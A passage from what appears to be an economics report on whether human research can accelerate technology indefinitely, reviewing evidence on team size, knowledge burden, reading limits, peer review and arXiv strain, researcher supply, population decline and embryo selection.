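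This is the best evidence that new knowledge itself enlarges teams. The effect is small, though, and team size rose by 23 percent even in subfields where Soviet mathematics was weak. The gap between the groups took about eight years to become statistically significant, and the result is no longer significant when all 33 subfields are included by rank. The design cannot estimate β because it measures how mathematicians organised their work, not how much each discovered. An influx of new theorems creates opportunities as well as more to learn, and either could make a partner useful.

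Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected American ones. More than 1,000 emigrated, many of them to the United States. Americans who worked on similar problems then published less than expected from their earlier careers, and fewer of them wrote outstanding papers. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The immigrants' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total increased greatly.

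The episode is better evidence that talented people add little when jobs and readers' attention are fixed than that λ is close to zero. More mathematicians producing the same amount of mathematics would suggest a low λ if they had all stayed in research, but universities did not create a post for every newcomer, and journals had limited space. When an immigrant takes a job and an American leaves research, the number of active researchers stays the same, so total output would hardly change even if λ were one. A government that wanted more discoveries would have to create more research posts, and even then the new papers would compete for the same readers.

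### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its allies, and a boycott prolonged the break into the 1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, found that scientists cited recent work from the other side less often. It also compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best foreign research with those whose fields had relied on research from home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, did less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 percent.

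This shows that other people's discoveries make researchers more productive, which is the effect that lowers β in the idea production function, but it does not show that β is negative. A British chemist who could not read German journals lost the benefit of German discoveries, but those discoveries had still used up some of the easy finds. The comparison therefore captures mainly how existing knowledge helps research and leaves out much of how it makes new discoveries harder.

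Journals also cannot replace teachers for beginners, though established scientists can learn a new result from a paper. Borjas and Doran cite Waldinger's research on the star scientists who left Germany in the Nazi era. Doctoral students who lost their supervisors did worse, but colleagues who stayed behind showed no loss of productivity.

### Laboratory groups

Psychologists and anthropologists have studied how skills pass from person to person by giving volunteers a task and letting them copy others. Many of these experiments test the idea that small, isolated populations, such as Tasmania's, may have lost skills because copying is imperfect. Suppose each learner has a 10 percent chance of matching or surpassing the best teacher. The chance that at least one learner succeeds is 19 percent in a group of two and 81 percent in a group of 16. Larger groups should therefore lose fewer skills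 and improve them more often. The benefit of each additional person shrinks as the group grows, so the group of 16 has eight times as many people as the group of two but only about four times the chance of success.

| Experiment | Task | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and Millen (2010) | folding paper aeroplanes | one to three people to learn from | no benefit from more people |
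| Derex and colleagues (2013) | designing arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer | groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 | larger groups kept and improved more skills |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) | image editing; tying knots | one or five people to learn from | five gave better results in both tasks |
| Derex and Boyd (2016) | combining ingredients into a virtual remedy | groups of six, fully or partly connected | partly connected groups found more complex remedies |

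In the experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, players first watched demonstrations of a simple task, making an arrowhead, and a harder one, making a net. They could then copy other members of their group as they tried to improve. The larger the group, the less the designs deteriorated, the more often someone improved them, and the more often the group kept both skills.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers in two experiments. In the first, over ten laboratory generations, people who could study the work of five predecessors became steadily better at reproducing a picture with editing software, while those who saw the work of only one did not improve. The second, on knot-tying, began with trained experts, and skill declined faster among learners who had a single teacher. In the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers outperformed everyone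 with one.

Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen may have got a null result because their task was simple. People can copy a paper aeroplane from one good example, so two more add little. The study also compared only very small numbers of people. The contrast with the other experiments suggests that extra people help most when a task is hard to learn, as research usually is.

Derex and Robert Boyd held the group size constant and varied who could see whose work. In fully connected groups, people copied the most successful player and soon all worked along the same line. In partly connected groups, different lines survived long enough for people to combine them, and some of these groups found complex remedies that no fully connected group found. λ therefore depends on how people organise research as well as on how many take part. If everyone follows the same few leaders, added researchers mostly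 duplicate each other's work, much as Chu and Evans suspect happens in very large scientific fields.

These experiments have an advantage over historical records, because the experimenter assigns people to groups and so knows that group size caused the difference. They support a λ above zero for hard tasks but do not give its value, since points in a game have no fixed relation to technology growth. They are even less informative about β, because the game's designer chooses how hard the next improvement will be, so that difficulty is not evidence of how hard the next improvement in physics would be.

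Another problem is that the groups were small. Going from two players to 16 takes three doublings, while going from 16 to the world's ten million researchers takes about 19 more. The volunteers also learned their task in minutes and had a known goal, whereas scientists train for years and have to choose what to work on. Because scientists write things down, they rarely lose a result the way the knot-tiers lost their skill, though a laboratory can lose a delicate technique when the last person who knows it retires.

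### A ceiling on accumulated knowledge

In Alex Mesoudi's models of cultural evolution (*Variable cultural acquisition costs constrain cumulative cultural evolution*, 2011), each generation has to learn the existing culture before it can add to it. As the culture grows, learning it takes more time and effort, until people have none left for innovation.

A simplified model shows how this affects β. In it, each unit of knowledge takes a fixed time to learn, and each researcher then adds a fixed amount in every remaining year of her career. β equals one divided by the share of her career that remains after learning. It is about 1 when learning takes almost no time, 2 when it takes half the career, and 10 when it takes nine tenths. Adding researchers makes knowledge approach its ceiling faster but does not raise the ceiling.

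By this measure the ceiling is still far away. If a career runs from 18 to 68, Jones's shift in starting age from 23 to 31 reduces the share of the career that remains from 90 to 74 percent and raises β from 1.1 to 1.35. If the starting age kept rising by eight years per century, it would take more than four centuries to reach 68. Specialisation postpones the ceiling further, because each person only has to learn enough of the culture to contribute to a team. The drawbacks of dividing knowledge among more and more people will probably matter well before training fills a lifetime.

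### Compressing what people must learn

All of this assumes that knowledge accumulates, but *Against the Burden of Knowledge* argues that good new ideas often replace old ones. Astronomers once had to master a system of circles upon circles to predict how the planets moved, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's sun-centred model made much of it unnecessary. Symbolic notation did the same for algebra written out in words or geometry, and chemists no longer study alchemy. Tools also reduce how much people need to learn. A programmer can buy a laptop without knowing how to make a chip, and a biologist can use an electron microscope that she couldn't build.

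Copernicus is a less clear-cut case than the essay suggests, because his system still used small circles moving on larger ones, and Johannes Kepler needed decades of accumulated observations to replace them with ellipses. Tools also do not remove the burden entirely, because someone has to know how to build them, and users have to recognise when an instrument gives misleading results. But a student today learns Kepler's laws in an afternoon, so the time a discovery took is a poor guide to how long it takes to learn.

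Jones accepts that this can happen. He names scientific revolutions and faster-growing research opportunities as two ways to escape the burden, and adds that better teaching could help, though people can probably absorb knowledge only so fast. The clearest evidence of compression comes from Nobel laureates in physics. For about three decades, young people could reach the frontier quickly because much of the older theory mattered less. Then the new theory accumulated its own literature, and by the end of the twentieth century physicists were making their great discoveries later than chemists.

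A single revolution therefore lowers the burden only for a while. In Jones's formula with φ = 1 and a fixed capacity for learning, β is negative only if researchers need to learn less as their field's technology advances. Runaway growth would require textbooks, concepts and tools to keep reducing what researchers need to learn faster than new research adds to it.

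## Whether people can keep up with new knowledge

The third meaning of a singularity is change that people cannot follow. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, thought in 1945 that scientists were already falling behind. In *As We May Think*, he described researchers who had no time to grasp the findings of thousands of others, let alone remember them. He noted that biologists had overlooked Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity for a generation because Mendel's paper never reached the few people able to use it. He proposed the "memex", a desk that would store a person's library on microfilm and let her link related passages into trails for others to follow. The writer Alvin Toffler extended the worry to everyone in *Future Shock* (1970), arguing that too much change in too short a time leaves people disoriented and can make them ill.

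Bush and Toffler described different problems. An expert may lose track of her field even though its members together still follow it. Schools, courts and voters may also be decades behind results that the field itself understands. A loss of understanding would count as a singularity only if it affected whole research communities or society at large.

### What one expert can read

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and an expert has time to read 250 of them. If the literature doubles every 17 years and her successors read no faster, they can read an eighth of it after 17 years, a sixteenth after 34 and a sixty-fourth after 68. The growth rate in this example is constant and matches Bornmann and colleagues' average for the modern era. Even if reading capacity rose by 1 percent a year, the share would still halve about every 22 years.

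Reading capacity has grown, but it may have reached a limit. Carol Tenopir, Donald King and their colleagues have surveyed American academics since 1977, asking how many articles they had read in the past month. An article counts only if the reader went beyond the title and abstract.

| Survey | Articles per year | Minutes per article | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
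| US, 2005 | 281 | 31 | 144 |
| US, 2012 | 264 | 31 | 135 |
| International, 2018 | 239 | 59 | 234 |

The number of articles academics read almost doubled between 1977 and 2005, mainly because they spent less time on each. Tenopir and King suggested in 2008 that the time available for reading might be close to its maximum. In *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (2015), Tenopir, King and colleagues found that both the number of articles and the time per article had levelled off. They suspected that half an hour might be the least time anyone needs to read a paper usefully. Academics read slightly fewer articles in 2012 than in 2005, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to a correction in *Nature* quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less* (2014).

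These figures are rough because fewer than 8 percent of the academics invited in 2012 may have answered, and a few heavy readers raise the averages. The last row comes from *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019), which covers a different population, mostly engineers and social scientists from many countries. Half of them read ten articles a month or fewer, although the average was about 20.

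If the literature doubled every 17 years, it grew 4.2-fold between 1977 and 2012, while the number of articles each academic read grew 1.8-fold. The share of the literature that one reader could cover therefore fell by nearly 60 percent. Specialisation can make this loss harder to notice. If a field splits in two every 17 years and each expert follows only one half, the share of her own speciality that she can cover stays the same.

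### How a community can know more than its members

Few people need to read a quarter of their field. A doctor treating pneumonia needs to know which antibiotic works, and she can look it up in a guideline. The guideline's writers read reviews of the original trials. If each review condenses 20 papers, someone who reads 250 reviews a year covers 5,000 papers. Someone who instead reads 250 documents that each condense 20 reviews covers 100,000.

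Adding layers of summaries is a strong reply to Bush's worry that people can't keep up with new knowledge, as long as growth is exponential. A literature that doubles every 17 years takes about 73 years to grow 20-fold, so one new layer every 73 years would be enough to keep up. Under hyperbolic growth, people would have to add layers at ever shorter intervals.

Search also helps researchers keep up. According to Tenopir and King, the number of articles an American science professor found by searching rose from 17 a year in 1977 to 78 in 2005, and the number of journals she read articles from rose from 13 to 33. Researchers also learn from each other. In the 2012 survey, three quarters of academics already knew the information in the last article they had read, and about a fifth of these had first heard of it from a colleague, in conversation or by email.

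Another advantage of a community of human researchers is that the people who write papers can also check them. If the number of researchers doubles and each writes as many papers as before, both the papers to check and the people available to check them double. The load per person rises only if each researcher writes more, as has happened since 1996 according to Larivière's figures in Matthews. With the same number of reviewers per paper, each researcher would have had to review about twice as much in 2023 as in 1996.

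### When summaries fall behind

Medicine is the best test of summaries because it has organised them so thoroughly. In 1979 the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticised doctors for having no regularly updated summary of all relevant randomised trials, and volunteers later founded the Cochrane Collaboration to produce one. Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers (2010) estimated in *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day* that researchers published about 14 trials a day in 1979. By the late 2000s the daily total was 75 trials and 11 systematic reviews, which look for every study on a question and assess them by fixed rules. At half an hour each, one day's trials would take more than 37 hours to read, and even the reviews would take five and a half.

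About a decade later, *Epistemonikos*, a paper on a search tool for systematic reviews, put the number of new reviews at 104 a day. The definitions may differ, but reviews seem to have multiplied faster than trials ever did. Doctors now cannot keep up with either the trials or the reviews.

Up-to-date reviews covered only a small minority of trials in 2010, although researchers published enough reviews to cover far more. By the estimates that Bastian and colleagues cite, a typical review included between six and 16 trials, so 11 reviews a day could have covered between 66 and 176 trials, roughly as many as researchers published or more. But many reviews overlapped, and Cochrane could not keep even half of its own up to date. Some reviews were also too long to save readers time. Early Cochrane reviews typically ran to 10 or 20 pages, but reviews by government health agencies could run to several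 hundred, and were often longer than all the trial reports they summarised.

Researchers tried to solve the updating problem with "living" reviews, which they promise to revise as new studies appear. Covid-19 was a favourable test because people everywhere wanted answers. But *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* reports that teams never updated 13 of 25 such reviews, and updated only four of them more than once. Some questions may have been settled early, making updates unnecessary. Researchers also continued to duplicate each other's work. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* counts 97 living reviews on Covid-19, including four on the accuracy of rapid antigen tests and four on how well vaccines worked. Researchers fail to divide the work because nobody assigns it, and because they get less credit for updating an old review than for publishing a new one.

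### Checking new results

Researchers also have to find out which of their results are right. The usual first check is peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal accepts it. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026) describes the strain on peer review from an editor's point of view. Major databases indexed about 47 percent more articles in 2022 than in 2016, and editors have to invite more and more reviewers to get one suitable report.

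The total amount of peer review looks manageable. Moreno cites an estimate that researchers spent more than 100 million hours on it in 2020. That is about ten hours each for ten million researchers, far less than American academics spend reading. But the work is unevenly distributed. In biomedicine, 20 percent of researchers did between 69 and 94 percent of the reviews, although total capacity could have exceeded demand under several assumptions. Moreno therefore blames poor incentives and coordination more than a shortage of qualified people. For example, when a journal rejects a paper, its reviewers' reports often disappear, and the next journal asks new reviewers to repeat the work.

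Journal editors often cite a drop in the share of review invitations that reviewers accept. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that on one major submission system, this share fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. The drop is less alarming than it looks because the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number accepted did not fall. Peer review was also under strain before AI-written papers appeared. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015.

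It is harder to tell whether reviews have become shallower, but they were never thorough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and found that one human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points that another did. Two or three reviewers will therefore miss much of what a larger group would notice. Repeating a study is a stronger check than reviewing it, but Sobkowicz notes that replications are extremely rare in the social sciences and uncommon even in medicine. Much of the literature has therefore been only partly checked, and researchers find out which results hold up mainly when they try to build on them.

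Achim uses an economic model to show how cheaper research could increase output but reduce the amount of checked knowledge. In the model, strong researchers show their quality by submitting ambitious projects that weaker ones would find too costly to imitate. When research gets cheaper, imitation gets easier, so editors must demand still more ambitious projects to tell the two groups apart. These projects take longer to review. Eventually this takes too much reviewing time, so more of that time goes to weak papers. Reviewers who volunteer to help science then see less point in it and withdraw. If editors could see quality directly, cheaper research would do no such harm. The model does not estimate how close science is to the point where this harm begins.

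### The limit on preprints

A recent example comes from arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap and gives the submission counts that led to it: 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

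AI-written papers are part of the cause. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several articles, and a marked increase in dense papers written by AI. A small proportion of authors took up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers could wait for days or weeks. Submissions grew by about 9.6 percent a year between 2016 and 2024. If that rate had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, about 39 percent fewer than it did. AI may not account for all of the difference, and much AI-assisted work is sound.

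The limit did not reduce total submissions at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives a record 42,152 submissions for October. Each paper counts only towards the limit of the person who submits it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on "human bandwidth" instead of on how much science people are doing. She considers AI-assisted work human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. This report's definition of human-driven research also requires people to form the ideas, and many of the new papers would probably fail that condition. The overload at arXiv is therefore weak evidence of how much people would produce alone. Boboris notes that before AI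 there was a practical limit on how fast independent authors could write papers. When writing and checking both take human time, neither can easily get far ahead of the other. The arXiv overload came about because writing got faster and checking did not.

### Connections that nobody looks for

Search works best for someone who knows what to look for. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that blood flows less easily than normal in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that cuts off circulation to the fingers. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial found that it helped some patients. Specialists had known each finding for years, but nobody had connected them. Persi Diaconis had the same difficulty until he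 heard of the Soviet work on problems like his.

Useful connections between subjects become easier to miss as research specialises. The 241 subjects that Chu and Evans studied form 28,920 pairs. Twice as many subjects would form nearly 116,000 pairs, about four times as many, so if the research workforce only doubled, there would be half as many people per pair to look for connections. Most pairs have no useful connection, but nobody can know in advance which ones do.

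Better search may even narrow what researchers use. James Evans examined the citations in 34 million articles and found that as more of a journal's issues went online, scientists cited fewer of its articles. He suggested that researchers who search and follow links find what others already cite and miss articles they would have come across by accident while leafing through a journal. Tenopir and King reply that academics read more widely than before, cite only part of what they read, and still find about as many articles by browsing as they did in 1977. Both findings can be true if researchers encounter more ideas but build on fewer of them.

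These problems come from dividing knowledge among many people. They slow research down, but they do not make a community lose track of its field altogether. Mendel's case also shows that researchers can miss connections in a small literature, since his paper appeared in 1866, when journals published a tiny fraction of today's output.

### Institutions and the public

Part of Toffler's evidence came from studies that linked illness to the number of recent changes in a person's life, such as a bereavement, a divorce or a new job. People have always gone through such changes, so these studies cannot show that new technology makes anyone ill. How quickly skills become outdated is a better measure of how change affects working people.

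*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), by the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray, uses online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how much the skills employers wanted changed within each occupation. It describes a career as a race between learning on the job and old skills losing value. Graduates in fast-changing subjects such as computer science and engineering start with much higher pay than other graduates, but this advantage shrinks quickly. In an early draft of the paper, it fell by more than half in the first decade of work. Many of these graduates also move to occupations that change more slowly.

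If 5 percent of what a worker knows became useless every year, 60 percent would still be useful after ten years and 36 percent after twenty. She could keep up by learning a moderate amount each year, and new graduates would bring the latest skills with them. People would fall behind if skills lost their value faster than they could learn new ones. Deming and Noray's results show skills losing value much more slowly than that. The graduates' pay usually keeps rising with experience, only more slowly than other people's, and a few years of study still pay off for a long time.

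New technologies also reach most people slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, although newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Using a technology well can take longer still. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories had electrified just over half of their machinery by the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations opened. To benefit fully, owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

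People can adopt technologies faster without adapting to them faster. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress did not pass a law requiring national safety standards for cars until 1966. A technology that spreads in ten years instead of fifty gives lawmakers less time to learn from early mistakes, even if it is no harder to understand.

The effect of such a delay depends on how knowledge grows. Suppose institutions always take 17 years to absorb new knowledge. If knowledge doubles every 17 years, the share that is too new for them stays at half. If knowledge instead follows a hyperbola like von Foerster's, half of it is too new 17 years before the singularity, and about 94 percent is too new when one year remains. Under steady growth, institutions fall further behind in relative terms only if they become slower. The diffusion record suggests that adoption has become faster, while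 productivity growth in the leading economies has been steady or falling. Laws and schools may not have sped up in the same way, and there is no comparable record of how long they take to adapt.

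## How many researchers there could be, and how able

In semi-endogenous models, technology keeps growing exponentially only if research effort does, so future human-driven growth depends on where more researchers can come from. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division, gives UNESCO's latest worldwide figures. In 2023 there were 1,486 full-time equivalent researchers per million people, or about 12 million in all. Their number had grown by 4.4 percent a year since 2015, a rate that doubles it in 16 years.

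| Region | Researchers per million people, 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 4,952 | 4,864 |
| Europe and Northern America | 3,540 | 4,358 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 1,393 | 2,100 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 788 | 1,200 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 546 | 668 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 234 | 353 |
| World | 1,141 | 1,486 |

Sub-Saharan Africa has only 88 researchers per million people, about a fiftieth of the density in Europe and Northern America.

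Much of the recent growth comes from China. According to official figures in Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026), the country's research and development (R&D) work grew from 5.24 million person-years in 2020 to 7.95 million in 2025, or 8.7 percent a year. These totals include technicians and support staff. Researchers make up 42 percent of China's R&D personnel, according to the OECD (2026), so the country has roughly 3.3 million of them, about a quarter of the world total. China also spent $1,028 billion on R&D in 2024, slightly more than the United States' $1,009 billion, according to NCSES's *Discovery*, a US government statistical report that adjusts for price differences.

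Elsewhere the expansion has slowed. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, finds that annual growth in research employment fell after 2003, from 3.4 to 2.1 percent in the United States and from 4.1 to 2.8 percent in the OECD as a whole. With China and Russia added to the OECD, it fell only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. Jones is unsure how much weight to give the Chinese figures, because some of that research helps China catch up with existing technology without adding to the world's stock of ideas.

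### More people, a larger share and more schooling

The number of researchers can grow because there are more people or because a larger share of them do research. Between 2015 and 2023, world population growth accounted for about 1 percentage point of the 4.4 percent growth rate, and the rising share accounted for the other 3.4. Most of the growth therefore cannot continue indefinitely, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

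That ceiling is still far away. If the world's research density keeps rising at the same pace, it will take about 33 years to reach the present level of Europe and Northern America. Research density is also still rising in rich countries. In the average OECD country, researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of all workers between 2015 and 2024.

A third source of past growth is schooling, which makes each worker or researcher more productive. Jones estimates how much each source contributed to growth in US output per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year since the 1950s.

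| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | the length of a life |
| More people in paid work | 0.2 | everyone has a job |
| Talent and other resources in better uses | 0.3 | no waste is left |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | everyone does research |
| A growing population | 0.3 | births and deaths |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely, and it supplied less than a fifth of the total. Without the others, income per person would take more than two centuries to double instead of 35 years. Schooling may have already reached its limit. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later generations have not stayed longer.

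Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between the last two rows is its weakest part. He assumed that λ/β is one third, which attributes 0.3 points of growth to population growth, and assigned the rest of the growth in ideas to the growing share of researchers, which he did not measure directly. If the ratio were two thirds, population growth would account for a third of all growth, and the temporary sources for two thirds instead of more than 80 percent. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014), which contains an earlier version of the exercise, attributed over three quarters of growth to schooling and research intensity alone. It also suggested that China, India and other emerging economies could keep the number of researchers growing rapidly for another few decades.

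Better training probably cannot substitute for more researchers indefinitely, because its gains do not seem to compound across generations. They do compound in a 1988 model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which people who spend a fixed part of their time learning become more skilled at a constant percentage rate, generation after generation. Jones objects that this requires a child whose parents have twice the skills to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and he finds essentially no evidence for that. If each year of education instead raises a researcher's productivity by 5 percent, twenty years of it make her about 2.7 times as productive as someone without any. Her daughter gets the same gain from the same twenty years, so she is no more productive than her mother.

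### If the population shrinks

The United Nations (2024) projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100. Its full report, *World Population Prospects 2024*, puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from an estimate of about 30 percent a decade earlier.

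With λ = 1 and β = 3, a population 26 percent larger, with the same share of people doing research as today, would eventually raise the level of technology by only 8 percent. The effect could be smaller still because much of the increase will be in sub-Saharan Africa, where research jobs are scarcest. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) also reports a UN projection that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100.

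After the peak, the population may not stabilise. Women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, and a constant population requires about 2.1. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, works out what happens to technology if the number of people, and with it the number of researchers, shrinks by a constant percentage η every year. Technology then approaches a finite level

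A* = A₀(1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β),

where A₀ is its level at the start and g₀ its initial growth rate. People never stop having ideas in this model, but each generation is smaller than the last and adds less, so the total converges. Jones calls the outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. Even Romer's assumption that β is zero does not prevent it. The table applies his formulas to technology that grows by 1 percent a year at the start.

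| Yearly fall in population | Final level of technology, β = 3 | Final level of technology, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.4 times today's | 55 times today's |
| 0.5% | 1.9 times | 7.4 times |
| 1% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 2% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

A singularity can still occur with a shrinking population, but only if β is sufficiently negative. With β = −1, λ = 1 and the same initial growth, a population decline of 0.5 percent a year postpones the singularity from year 100 to year 139. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, the decline cancels the acceleration from negative β, and technology grows at a steady 1 percent a year forever.

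In Jones's main example, governments can reverse the decline by encouraging births, but only if they act before technology growth drops below about 0.1 percent a year. After that, the ideas additional children would contribute are worth so little compared with existing knowledge that even the best policy lets the population shrink.

He does not offer any of this as a forecast. Groups that have many children could come to make up more of the population, or people could live much longer. The share of people who do research could also rise. If the whole world reached the research density of Europe and Northern America, the number of researchers could stay constant for about 215 years while the population fell by 0.5 percent a year. Growth would still slow over that time if β is positive, as it does with any constant number of researchers.

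### Talent that research has missed

Most people who could do research never get the chance. Jones notes that only one or two people in a thousand work in research, and that China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. He can imagine the number of researchers rising three- to sevenfold as poorer countries develop. With λ/β at one third, that would eventually raise income per person by 44 to 91 percent. If half the gain came within a century, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher over that period.

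Women are another large pool of potential researchers. They make up 31.4 percent of the world's researchers, from 23.8 percent in Eastern Asia to 46.8 percent in Central Asia. The gap is wider among inventors. Jones cites Jean-Félix Brouillette's finding that women were less than 3 percent of US inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers behind this gap could raise US growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century.

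Family background also matters. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to tax records and, for some children, to school test scores. Children of the richest 1 percent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in early mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Contact with inventors in childhood strongly affected whether children became inventors, and girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who did. Bell and colleagues call the children who miss out "lost Einsteins". If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors.

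These recruits differ from the ones in Ekerdt and Wu's account, in which a growing research sector has to hire less able people. Someone kept out by poverty or discrimination may be better at research than many current researchers. But a fourfold rise in candidates does not create four times as many laboratories or salaries. If the number of posts stays the same, the gain is limited to how much better the newcomers are than the people they replace, much as Borjas and Doran found when Soviet mathematicians arrived in America.

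Migration can help talented people who are trained but lack good colleagues or equipment. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, followed medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They estimated that removing financial obstacles that keep top foreign talent from studying abroad could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42 percent. That figure depends on rich countries having room for the newcomers, and the gain would shrink as research conditions in their home countries improved.

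Institutions could also get more from the researchers they have. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary grants. The institute supports people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its biologists published 39 percent more papers, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. Some of this difference may arise because the institute chooses its scientists carefully and its name may attract citations. Scientists also could not all double their number of top papers, because only 1 percent of papers can be in the top 1 percent. A doubling of research output is therefore an optimistic guess at what reform could achieve everywhere.

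### Adding up the one-time gains

The next table puts these changes on a common scale by counting extra output per researcher as extra researchers. The last column again assumes λ = 1 and β = 3.

| Change | Research effort multiplied by | Eventual rise in technology |
|---|---|---|
| Population reaches its projected peak | 1.26 | 8% |
| The world reaches the research density of Europe and Northern America | 2.9 | 43% |
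| Everyone invents at the rate of white men from rich families | 4 | 59% |
| Financial barriers to migration fall | 1.4 | 12% |
| Better institutions double output per researcher | 2 | 26% |

Together, they would multiply research effort about 41-fold. This total is very generous because it applies an American estimate about inventors to researchers everywhere and counts some people twice, since a student from a poor country who moves abroad also appears in the row on research density. A more cautious total includes only the first two rows and equal numbers of men and women in research. In Europe and Northern America, where women are 35.6 percent of researchers, raising their number to match men's would increase the number of researchers by 29 percent. The cautious total is then slightly less than fivefold, in the middle of Jones's range.

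Speeding up technology tenfold for a decade would take a 200-fold rise in research effort, so even the generous total supplies only about a fifth of what is needed. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because effort would have to rise tenfold at the outset and 200-fold within ten years, while children who meet an inventor at school this year will not be doing research for another two decades.

The same gains look more useful over a longer period. If the fivefold increase were spread over 60 years, research effort would grow by 2.6 percent a year and support technology growth of about 0.9 percent a year, close to the present rate. The 41-fold increase over the same period would support about 2 percent. Unused talent could plausibly prevent a slowdown for most of this century, and with luck double the growth rate, but growth would fade once that talent was fully used.

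### Selecting for ability

The remaining possibility is to raise the ability of future researchers beyond what education can do. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by creating several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choosing the one with the most favourable genes for intelligence. The genetic potential of a couple's embryos varies, with an estimated standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points.

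| Selection | Maximum gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for five generations | less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for ten generations | less than 130 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. Repeating the selection works better because each generation reshuffles the genes of embryos already above average. Shulman and Bostrom discuss doing this in a laboratory by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, which would avoid waiting for each generation to grow up. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but the human version remains experimental.

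The estimates also assume that geneticists can predict an embryo's potential perfectly, which is far beyond their current ability. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated that the genetic scores of the time would give an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, with wide variation between families. They tested the method on height in large families with grown children, and in most families the child with the highest genetic score was not the tallest. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising a gain of more than six points from choosing the best of ten embryos. Nobody has yet been able to check such promises against the adult abilities of the selected children.

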